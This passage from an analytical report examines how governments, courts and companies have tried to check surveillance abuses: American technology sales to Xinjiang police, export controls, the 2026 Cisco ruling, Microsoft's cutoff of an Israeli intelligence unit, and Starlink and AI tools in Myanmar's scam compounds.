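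Even people who win in court may get nothing. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who sued over the seizure of their land. In June 2015 a judge ruled the seizure illegal. Within weeks the police had rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers, and officials told the Yangs that the ruling would not stand. When the family later tried to take their complaint to Beijing, the police used their travel and phone records to stop them. Nobody had accused the Yangs of terrorism, so a Uyghur flagged by the platform could presumably expect even less from a judge.

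### What American companies supplied

Much of the surveillance equipment came from abroad, which gave the governments of supplier countries some leverage that people in China lacked. According to Kang, American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years. Kang's investigation draws on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, government documents, thousands of purchasing records and more than 100 interviews. German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold equipment, but American firms were by far the largest suppliers.

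Many of the sales were for the Golden Shield, a project to computerise the Chinese police. The government began planning it soon after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. In 2009 IBM worked on it with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor. One aim in Huadi's blueprint was to "consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM later bought i2, a program that helps police analyse connections between people, and licensed Landasoft to sell it in China. Landasoft then made its own version. One of its project managers wrote in an email, "The platform is developed based on i2." Xinjiang's police systems also ran on Oracle and Microsoft software, and the American company Thermo Fisher supplied the region's police with some of their DNA equipment.

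IBM called any dealings it may have had with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". It said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to the Xinjiang and Tibet police since 2015, and had no record of i2 going to Xinjiang's police. Leaked emails and marketing posts show that Chinese sales agents sold i2 in Xinjiang anyway. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that sells through agents may not know who ends up with its product.

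Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it "knowingly sold" technology to the military or police for updates to the Golden Shield. Landasoft opened accounts with Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services in 2018. Amazon said Landasoft had used its service only briefly and very little, and not for the Xinjiang software. A cloud company can cut off a customer long after the sale, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025, but a company that sells a server has much less control over it years later.

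IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon all said they followed export law, and they may well have. Four lawyers told the Associated Press that such sales might have gone against at least the spirit of the law. Raj Bhala, a trade law professor at the University of Kansas, called them the kind of grey area he would put in an exam.

### The American ban on police equipment

Congress suspended exports of crime control equipment to China in early 1990, after the army killed protesters in Beijing the previous June. The ban still applies unless the president waives it. It covers goods recognisably for police use, such as handcuffs, shock batons and fingerprint analysers. It largely does not cover servers, databases, hard drives and ordinary chips, which the police can buy for the same reasons a bank would.

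The gap in American export controls is clearest with fingerprints. Kang reports that Huadi worked with IBM to build China's national fingerprint database. IBM replied that it had never sold China any "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" in violation of American law. But a general database program can store fingerprints without counting as a fingerprint product, so IBM could have supplied the important part of the system legally.

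Exporters can easily follow a narrow list and customs officers can check it, whereas a ban on everything useful to the police would cover most of the computer industry. But the narrow list had little effect on digital surveillance. American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms while the ban was in force.

### The Entity List

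In October 2019 the US Commerce Department began to restrict particular buyers in Xinjiang by adding 28 organisations to its Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Foreign organisations on the list cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence, including some products made abroad with American parts or know-how. Twenty of the 28 were Xinjiang police bodies. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

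Listing the Xinjiang police bureaus closed the largest gap in the 1990 ban, since sellers need a licence to supply a listed bureau with even an ordinary American hard drive. But the list only works if the government knows who will finally use the product. A reseller can buy the drive and pass it on, which is illegal if the seller knows where it is going, but hard to detect. Police forces elsewhere in China were not on the list, although many run similar systems. The department also missed the company that had supplied the Xinjiang platform, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC, and did not add it until July 2021.

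American sales slowed considerably from 2019. Nvidia and Intel had been helping China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, and stopped when the sanctions came in. IBM also ended its relationship with Huadi that year. The listings were probably one reason for the slowdown, but companies were also under public pressure. Thermo Fisher had said in February 2019, eight months before the listings, that it would stop selling its DNA equipment in Xinjiang.

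According to Kang, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware were still selling cloud software and storage as late as 2022 to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, or to bodies that supplied data to those police. That year Seagate advertised hard drives "tailor made" for Chinese AI video systems that would help police to "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on a blacklist. Chinese police systems still depend on Nvidia and Intel chips, and third parties often hold the contracts to maintain older American equipment.

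Chinese companies have replaced some of the American products and built on others. Despite the listing, Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. Engineers told the Associated Press that when Xinjiang was building its system, officials preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, which performed better and worked with the American systems they already had. Export controls would therefore probably have done more damage in 2016 than in 2019. China now sells surveillance technology to other countries, including Iran and Russia, and American controls cover those sales only if the products contain enough American technology.

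It is harder to show that the listings helped anyone in Xinjiang. In December 2019, two months after the listings, the regional governor said that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". The timing is weak evidence that foreign pressure worked, because the government had other reasons to wind the camps down, including their cost and the damage to its reputation. OHCHR found signs that the authorities had moved from camps to long prison sentences, and noted that the laws behind the campaign remained in place.

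### The European Union's rules

Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had also sold surveillance tools to Chinese police forces or institutions connected to them. The EU updated its export rules in September 2021. An exporter now needs a licence for an unlisted "cyber-surveillance item" if a national authority warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter discovers such a risk through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

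In principle this suits Xinjiang better than either American measure, because it can cover a product that is not on any list and a buyer that nobody has blacklisted. But the EU defines cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. The gates that secretly copy phone data would probably fit that definition. The police cameras on Xinjiang's streets are in plain view, and a general-purpose database is not specially designed for surveillance. In 2024 the European Commission advised exporters that facial recognition could be covered, depending on what the product was designed to do.

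Each of the EU's 27 members decides on its own export licences, and they publish little about individual refusals. No good public evidence shows that the rule has stopped a sale to Xinjiang. The rule also came nearly five years after the mass detentions began, when the authorities there had already bought most of what they needed.

### Suing the suppliers

Export controls give victims no compensation, so some have sued. The most important case concerned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, but its outcome also affects Uyghurs. In 2011 practitioners sued Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment, and some of its executives. They alleged that Cisco had customised Golden Shield technology in California, and that Chinese police had used it to find and torture them. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes from their account,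 in which one woman said that officers referred to information from the Golden Shield during sessions in which they beat her with an electric baton.

The plaintiffs had some evidence of what Cisco knew about its customers. In a 2008 presentation, the company said its products could identify more than 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). Cisco denied involvement in the abuses and warned of a flood of lawsuits over legal exports of "off-the-shelf goods and services". The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether Cisco had supplied a standard product or a tool for persecution.

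The lawsuit relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that allows foreigners to sue in American federal courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed for a few modern human rights claims under this law. It later excluded foreign corporations and required that substantial conduct take place in the United States. Plaintiffs therefore could not use the law against Hikvision, but they might have been able to use it against a company that did the work in California. A federal appeals court let the case against Cisco proceed in 2023. In February 2026 the US government asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision, as Law360 (2026) reported.

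On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms. That leaves only three kinds of claim that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The court also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who merely aid torture. The formal judgment, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), also orders the plaintiffs to pay Cisco $3,685.64 in costs.

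Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned mainly that human rights cases of this kind affect foreign policy, which judges are badly placed to conduct, and that the power to create new grounds for suing belongs to Congress. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supported Cisco in court, welcomed the decision because the plaintiffs wanted American companies to pay for abuses that others had allegedly committed. That objection is reasonable if a company sold standard routers, but much weaker if it designed a system to find members of a banned religion, which is what the plaintiffs wanted the chance to prove.

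Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the court was overruling its 2004 decision without admitting it, although Congress had left that decision alone for more than twenty years. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) adds that when Congress passed the torture law, a House committee wrote that the 1789 statute "should remain intact". The post was written by someone who had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, but the committee's words undercut Barrett's argument that the torture law was an alternative to the 1789 statute.

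A Uyghur who wanted to sue an American supplier for complicity would now face the same obstacle. Such suits were already difficult. By 2022 people had filed only about 300 under the 1789 law and won 52, according to Scheffer. Victims can still try state courts, claims based on foreign law, an American statute on human trafficking, or courts abroad. In 2021 French judges charged executives of Amesys, a French company, with complicity in torture over an internet surveillance system it had sold to Gaddafi's Libya. But Amesys had made that sale more than a decade earlier, and prosecutors would need a similar connection to their own country to act over Xinjiang.

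### Late controls and mixed motives

Critics can argue that the American controls came too late. Congress had demanded explanations from technology companies in the 2000s, after reports that Chinese police were using their products against dissidents. The Entity List additions came nearly three years after the mass detentions began and about four years after Landasoft showed its copy of i2 at a trade fair in Xinjiang. By then, American companies had taught their Chinese customers how such systems worked.

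Critics also suspect that the United States was using Uyghurs as a pretext to hold back a commercial rival. The Commerce Department announced the 2019 additions in the same week as trade talks with China, although it said the two were unrelated. China accused the United States of using human rights as an excuse to interfere. President Trump said in 2020 that he had held off on sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang because he was negotiating a trade deal. In 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Twenty former officials and security experts objected that the chips would end up with China's military and intelligence services.

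This record supports the charge that US policy was inconsistent better than the charge that human rights were only a pretext. A government that cared only about weakening its rival would probably not have put county police bureaus on the list, since they are not competitors. Rivalry may have helped bring about the controls, because campaigners had complained about these sales for years before the US government acted. But controls that depend on rivalry are unreliable. If a president can trade them away for a better deal on soybeans or a share of chip sales, companies and Chinese police have less reason to believe they will last.

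The case for controls is also stronger for future sales than for what the police have already bought. Police systems still need chips, replacement parts and software updates, and refusing to supply these can make the systems more expensive to run and expand. Refusal is worthwhile even if a Chinese firm gets the contract, because it keeps the supplier state's own companies from taking part in the abuse. Some Uyghurs in exile lobby for controls in Washington or Brussels. But people in Xinjiang would risk detention by contacting these exiles, and neither government has to answer to people in Xinjiang when it grants a licence.

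## Microsoft, the Israeli military and Palestinian phone calls

In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Seven weeks later, Microsoft shut off some of the unit's services. The company was enforcing its own terms of service, and no government had told it to. The Israeli military holds power over millions of Palestinians who cannot vote in Israeli elections.

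### Who governs the West Bank and Gaza

Israel captured both territories in the war of 1967. In the West Bank, now home to about 3 million Palestinians, the Israeli military commander took over all the powers of government. Agreements in the 1990s transferred some of these powers to a new Palestinian Authority, which runs schools and clinics and polices the main towns. Israel kept full control of about 60 percent of the land and overall responsibility for security, and its troops raid the towns the Authority polices. Israel also controls the radio frequencies and much of the infrastructure that Palestinian phone companies rely on, so its intelligence services can easily intercept calls.

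Mahmoud Abbas won a four-year term as the Authority's president in 2005. Hamas, an Islamist movement that Israel, the United States and the European Union list as a terrorist organisation, won the parliamentary election a year later. Abbas called off the elections planned for 2021, saying Israel had not agreed to let Palestinians vote in East Jerusalem. His critics thought he feared losing. He was still president, and had not faced re-election, when the phone archive came into use in 2022.

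Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coastal waters and most of the crossings. Hamas drove out the Palestinian Authority's forces in 2007 and then ruled without holding elections. On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed nearly 1,200 people, and Israel invaded Gaza. When a ceasefire began two years later, Israeli troops held about half of the territory and Hamas controlled most of the rest.

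Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote for the Israeli parliament, while Israeli settlers in the West Bank can. Palestinian citizens of Israel can vote too, but most Palestinians in East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed, are not citizens and can vote only in city elections. Residents of the occupied territories may petition Israel's Supreme Court, and some have won. In 2004, the court made the army reroute part of its separation barrier. Surveillance is harder to challenge than a visible barrier because people seldom know that an army has recorded their calls.

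### The law of occupation

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army occupies territory once it has actual authority over it, whether or not it has any right to be there. Article 43 requires the occupier to restore and maintain public order and safety as far as possible, and to respect the existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". The occupier gains no sovereignty and is supposed to govern as a temporary administrator. The law gives the inhabitants protection but no say in who runs the administration.

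The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 sets out much of that protection. It forbids an occupier to punish people collectively or to move its own civilians into the territory. Article 27 requires respect for people's persons, honour and family rights, but permits measures of control and security that the war makes necessary. Neither treaty mentions phone interception. Clearly, an army may gather intelligence on people planning attacks. Recording a whole population's calls is much harder to defend as necessary, and no security need justifies searching the recordings for a pretext to arrest someone. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy and correspondence. The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the covenant applies in the occupied territories, but Israel disagrees.

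Israel has long argued that the West Bank is disputed territory, because no state had recognised sovereignty there before 1967. It denies that the Geneva Convention formally applies but says it follows the humanitarian provisions. Israel's own Supreme Court treats military rule in the West Bank as an occupation and applies the Hague Regulations.

In July 2024, the International Court of Justice advised, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territories was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The court reasoned that Israel was using its position as occupier to annex land and make its control permanent, which violated the ban on acquiring territory by force and the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It added that other states must not help maintain the situation. That September, the UN General Assembly demanded that Israel end the occupation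 within 12 months, as Amnesty International recounts.

Advisory opinions are not binding, and Israel rejected this one. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the Jewish people were not occupiers in their own land. His government said the opinion ignored Israel's security and that only negotiations could settle the conflict. Julia Sebutinde, the court's vice-president, dissented, partly because she thought the judges lacked balanced information. An occupier keeps its duties towards the inhabitants even if its presence is unlawful, so the opinion left the military responsible for order in the West Bank. The opinion did not set up a body to supervise the military's use of technology there.

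### How the phone archive worked

The intelligence unit was Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency. Yossi Sariel, its commander from 2021 to 2024, wanted to move the unit's data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out storage and computing power. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reconstructs the project from leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The newspaper investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call.

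Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021. According to internal records, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and apparently did not mention phone calls, while Nadella supported moving up to 70 percent of the unit's data to Azure in stages. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained.

Before the move, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, whom officers had to choose in advance, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, the unit could record nearly everyone and keep the calls for about a month, or longer if it wished, so officers could listen to calls a person had made before coming under suspicion. By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent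 to about 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Some of this data may have belonged to other units.

Three sources from Unit 8200 told The Guardian that the archive had helped the military prepare airstrikes in Gaza. When officers planned to kill someone in a crowded area, they also examined calls by people nearby. In the West Bank, some sources said, colleagues had used recordings to blackmail or detain people. When there was no good reason for an arrest, one said, "that's where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the archive had also prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. That is plausible, since officers could hear people discuss violence, although the archive did not prevent the attack of 7 October. The sources were all anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how often the archive served any of these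 purposes.

The Israeli military said that it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and followed international law in countering terrorism. After publication, it said that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Microsoft's later findings are hard to reconcile with this denial, unless the military meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data themselves.

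### Two reviews and a partial shutdown

In May 2025, after earlier press reports about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

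Nine days after the Guardian published more precise allegations in August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate them. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

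Microsoft said the decision applied a principle it had held for more than two decades. Pressure clearly mattered too. An employee had interrupted Nadella's conference speech in May, 60 investors had demanded a review of the company's oversight in July, and protesters had entered Smith's office in August. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

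By then the archive had apparently left the Netherlands. The Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have been moved soon after its first article, and that Unit 8200 planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli media quoted military officials as saying the unit had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. Officials had reason to play down the loss, but a unit with seven weeks' warning could easily have copied what it needed. The shutdown was probably more an expense and inconvenience for the unit than a loss of intelligence.

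The consequences inside Microsoft came later, in May 2026, when Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after four years, along with several managers responsible for governance. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters had investigated whether the Israeli office had been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

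Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. It said Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It also promised better guidance for staff, an anonymous channel for their concerns, and a review of how it manages employees with foreign security clearances. It still sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel.

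Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the September shutdown an important first step but said Microsoft should review all its business with Israeli authorities. The day after Microsoft announced the shutdown, Human Rights Watch and other groups had written to the company, asking it to suspend any service that contributed to abuses. They relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft endorses but no court enforces.

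### Terms of service as regulation

Microsoft's terms worked somewhat like the conditions of a licence. The ministry accepted them when it signed the contract, so Microsoft could enforce them without needing legal authority over Israel. It could also enforce them remotely by disabling accounts, as a satellite operator can disable terminals.

But Microsoft was poorly placed to inspect its customer. Neither the company nor Covington opened the military's files. They relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They could learn from these how much storage the ministry bought, but not whose calls were stored there. There is a good reason for this restraint, since a company that read its customers' files whenever somebody accused them of wrongdoing would endanger the privacy of hospitals and opposition parties too. In this case, however, it made it harder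 to find out whether the military was violating the privacy of millions of people.

Microsoft could have learned more from its own staff. The leaked documents suggest its engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some employees in Israel had served in Unit 8200, and one source said the project's purpose was easy to guess. Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance. If so, what its engineers knew did not reach the people who enforced the terms.

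Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying it examined whether Israeli staff felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military. The new rules on security clearances may help with this, but only partly, because Microsoft promises to obey each country's clearance laws, which can forbid employees to tell headquarters what a customer is doing.

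The company's sanction also covered only its own products, so Unit 8200 could look for another American supplier, whereas an export control binds every firm in the supplier state. Globes reports that defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which won a large Israeli government contract called Nimbus in 2021. Both companies agreed to keep data in Israel, beyond the reach of foreign regulators, and are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. A government that expects human rights objections can therefore favour suppliers that accept contracts limiting their ability to object.

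### What European regulators did

The unit went ahead despite a 2022 warning from Israel's justice ministry that French and German laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Those laws require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations. +972 Magazine reports that the ministry expected a similar Dutch law.

Campaigners eventually used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies to companies established in the EU when they handle personal data as part of their business there, wherever the servers are and whatever the nationality of the people concerned. A Palestinian in Hebron can therefore have rights against Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. Under the GDPR, the Israeli military was the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and Microsoft was the processor, which handles the data on the controller's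 behalf.

This arrangement makes the law harder to enforce. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2019, a foreign controller does not come under the GDPR just because it hires a European processor, although the processor still has its own duties, such as keeping data secure and warning the customer if its instructions seem to break the law. Microsoft might also argue that military intelligence falls outside the GDPR, which exempts member states' national security work, but that argument looks weak. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that a commercial transfer of data to the United States did not escape the regulation merely because American agencies might use the data for national security, and renting storage to a foreign army is also a commercial service.

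Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator because Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland. On 3 December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the commission to investigate Microsoft's work for the Israeli military and stop any unlawful processing. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reported that the council filed internal Microsoft documents and said it was acting for residents of Gaza and the West Bank, and for people in the EU who often speak to them. Employees cited in the complaint alleged that Microsoft had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft replied that the customer had chosen to move its data in August. The commission said it was assessing the complaint,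 according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

The Dutch government had declined to step in, although most of the data was in the Netherlands. Christine Teunissen, an opposition member of parliament, questioned the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, who replied two days before Microsoft's shutdown. In the published exchange, *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he said that data centres did not have to tell the authorities what kind of data they held, and that he had no legal power to investigate it. He added that independent regulators and prosecutors could act if they saw grounds to, and that Microsoft was conducting its own investigation.

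In December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate a different system, Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that users submit fingerprints and photographs, and that some must send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank. Amnesty International's technical staff found that Microsoft's Dutch servers handled some of the app's functions. The Israeli defence ministry unit that runs the app says using it is "entirely voluntary" and that people can get the same services in other ways. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators.

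The Irish regulator was also looking into the app and said in late 2026 that it was waiting for Microsoft's answers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Neither authority is known to have issued a decision on the phone calls. Both have powers that Microsoft's lawyers lacked or chose not to use. They can demand access to personal data, order a company to stop processing it, and fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. Complainants can take the regulator to court if it fails to deal with their case. But the recordings had probably left Europe before the Irish council filed its complaint, and a regulator in Dublin is unlikely to be able to inspect a military server in Israel.

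### Who should make the decision

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that intelligence agencies need an outside check because they have strong incentives to expand surveillance, especially after a failure like that of 7 October, and courts tend to defer to them on security. He thinks cloud companies now have the power to provide that check, but questions how well placed they are to use it. It is unclear how much a company should refuse to sell. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, it might also have to stop selling the unit Word and Excel. Security agencies may also avoid foreign suppliers that can cut them off.

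Microsoft does not answer to the public either. Smith wrote that it "is not a government or a country", and that like any company it decides what to offer its customers. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded and the Israelis it was meant to protect could not vote on the decision or appeal against it. The new reporting channel is for employees. Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, who in December 2025 rejected a proposal to assess whether the company's human rights checks worked. Another proposal, on the risks of data centres in countries with human rights problems, was due for a vote on 8 December 2026. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported it, so Norwegian voters have an indirect say in Microsoft's conduct that Palestinians lack.

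Even so, no public authority had stopped the storage by the time Microsoft acted. The Israeli state ran the archive, the Palestinian Authority had no power over it, and the American government did not restrict the service. The Dutch minister said the matter was not his to investigate, and the Irish regulator did not receive the complaint until December. Victims had few other ways to seek redress. That month, a group of lawyers warned Microsoft in Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025) that it could face civil and criminal liability for complicity. Six months later, the US Supreme Court's ruling for Cisco closed the main route for foreigners to bring such claims in American federal courts.

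Governments did not act, and that is enough to defend the shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its own service, and a company should not wait for an order before it stops helping a customer spy on a whole population. But government inaction is a poor reason to leave such decisions to companies in future, because they could also cut off a hospital or a dissident group without a hearing. Berger suggests that companies publish clear policies on what customers may do, which would at least let outsiders challenge inconsistent decisions. He also raises the possibility of giving the American government, Israel's main arms supplier, a say in such cutoffs, though he warns that it might restrict companies hastily.

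## Fraud compounds and satellite internet in Myanmar

SpaceX, the American company that runs the satellite internet service Starlink, often cannot tell who is using its dishes in Myanmar. It has no licence there, so people buy the equipment abroad and use it through a roaming service, and dealers resell some of it on a black market. Some dishes end up on the roofs of walled compounds where criminal gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. Since 2023, foreign police, neighbouring governments and SpaceX have all tried to close these compounds or disconnect them. These efforts have freed thousands of workers, but the gangs have continued to build compounds.

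### Who holds the border

Myanmar fell into civil war after the coup of February 2021. The military held elections in stages in December 2025 and January 2026, after its election commission had dissolved the party that won the previous vote. No voting took place in much of the territory held by the military's opponents, and the constitution reserves a quarter of the seats for serving officers. The elections produced a pro-military parliament and a new government, which the generals presented as a return to democracy. The rival National Unity Government, whose ambassador still holds Myanmar's UN seat, rejected the vote as a sham.

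Many of the compounds are near Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border in Karen State, where the military shares control with local militias. The most important militia is the Karen National Army, which called itself the Karen Border Guard Force until 2024. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) holds land further south and also sides with the military. Both descend from the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel movement that has fought the central government since 1949. Residents did not elect the militias' commanders and cannot remove them.

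The best-known compound, Shwe Kokko, began as a business deal. Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko* (2026) recounts that Saw Chit Thu, who led the Border Guard Force militia, agreed in December 2016 to provide security for a new city that the Chinese businessman She Zhijiang would finance. Myanmar's elected government approved $22.5 million of villas there in 2018, then began investigating illegal casinos in 2020. After the coup, the militia reportedly persuaded the military to let building continue in return for military support. Shwe Kokko now covers eight or nine square kilometres.

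Ruser (2025), in *Scamland Myanmar*, explains why the military might tolerate this. Since the 1960s it has kept allied militias loyal by overlooking their illegal businesses instead of paying them. As it lost territory, it had fewer mines and forests to offer them, and fraud replaced that income. Ruser concludes that the military cannot seriously attack the compounds without losing allies it needs to survive. OCCRP's *Myanmar Militia Group at Center of Cyber-scam Network, Activists Say* quotes an estimate that compounds under the Border Guard Force took in $3.8 billion a year and may have passed more than $700 million of it to the militia. These figures are rough, but even a tenth of the militia's estimated share would pay for many soldiers.

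The militia's spokesman says it only leases land and has no part in any crime. The military blames foreign gangs and the rebels it says shelter them. In March 2026 it accused the KNU of protecting Shwe Kokko, which the KNU does not control.

### How a compound works

The larger compounds resemble small towns, with dormitories, shops, high walls and armed guards. Recruiters advertise well-paid jobs in Thailand and smuggle applicants across the river, or they kidnap people. AFP's *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown* follows a 25-year-old Chinese villager, called Sun in the article, who said he was abducted in the Thai border town of Mae Sot and sold to a compound for about $20,000. Supervisors used electric rods to beat workers who slacked or disobeyed. Other workers go willingly, and skilled programmers can earn high salaries.

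The most notorious fraud is known as pig butchering. A worker pretends to be an attractive stranger, builds a romance or friendship online and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Beginners send the opening messages and pass anyone who responds to a more experienced colleague. AP's *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whose bosses gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

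C4ADS, an American research group that worked with the Associated Press (AP), examined two sets of tools that scammers used (C4ADS 2026). One translates between more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps a worker play a character with expert knowledge. The other manages conversations on 15 messaging platforms, writes automatic replies, and uses AI to monitor the workers' behaviour and changes in their targets' mood. Compounds also recruit "AI models", people who take video calls while deepfake software puts the invented character's face over their own. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings, and Google said that it disrupts scammers who misuse its tools.

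Nobody has counted the workers in Myanmar's scam compounds, but Ruser cites a 2023 estimate by the UN human rights office of at least 120,000 people, most of them trafficked. A senior Thai police official told AFP in 2025 that up to 100,000 might be working along the Thai border alone. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) lists 102 suspected sites in the country and reports signs of forced labour or other abuse at about half of all the sites it studied. An estimate in OCCRP's article puts the yearly takings of Chinese-run syndicates in Myanmar at $15.3 billion. Scam victims often keep quiet out of shame, so police figures probably miss much of the loss.

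### Chinese pressure and Thai power cuts

China first acted on its own border with Myanmar. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups attacked the military and its allies in northern Shan State and promised to close the compounds there. Local forces handed suspects over to Chinese police at the border. Ruser writes that the armed groups removed compounds from the areas they captured, but the gangs mostly moved to places under the military's influence. In September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of one syndicate to death, and China executed them the following January.

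In January 2025 a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, said traffickers had lured him to Thailand with a fake casting call and taken him to a compound in Myanmar. Chinese tourists began to avoid Thailand, and Beijing demanded action. In February Thailand cut off electricity and internet to five zones along its border with Myanmar, and the militias released about 7,000 people, about 5,400 of them Chinese. Armed men collected Sun from his compound on 12 February, and he was back in Thailand within hours. China treated the people it brought home as suspects, and Sun was still on bail months later.

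The cuts restrained the compounds only briefly. AFP's satellite images show building work resuming within weeks, and at least five new ferry crossings to supply compounds from the Thai bank. By December, C4ADS had found construction at 14 of 21 known compounds since the start of the year (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*). Some compounds had installed solar panels. Others may have obtained new internet cables, since in March 2026 Thai authorities discovered lines running through pipes under the border river.

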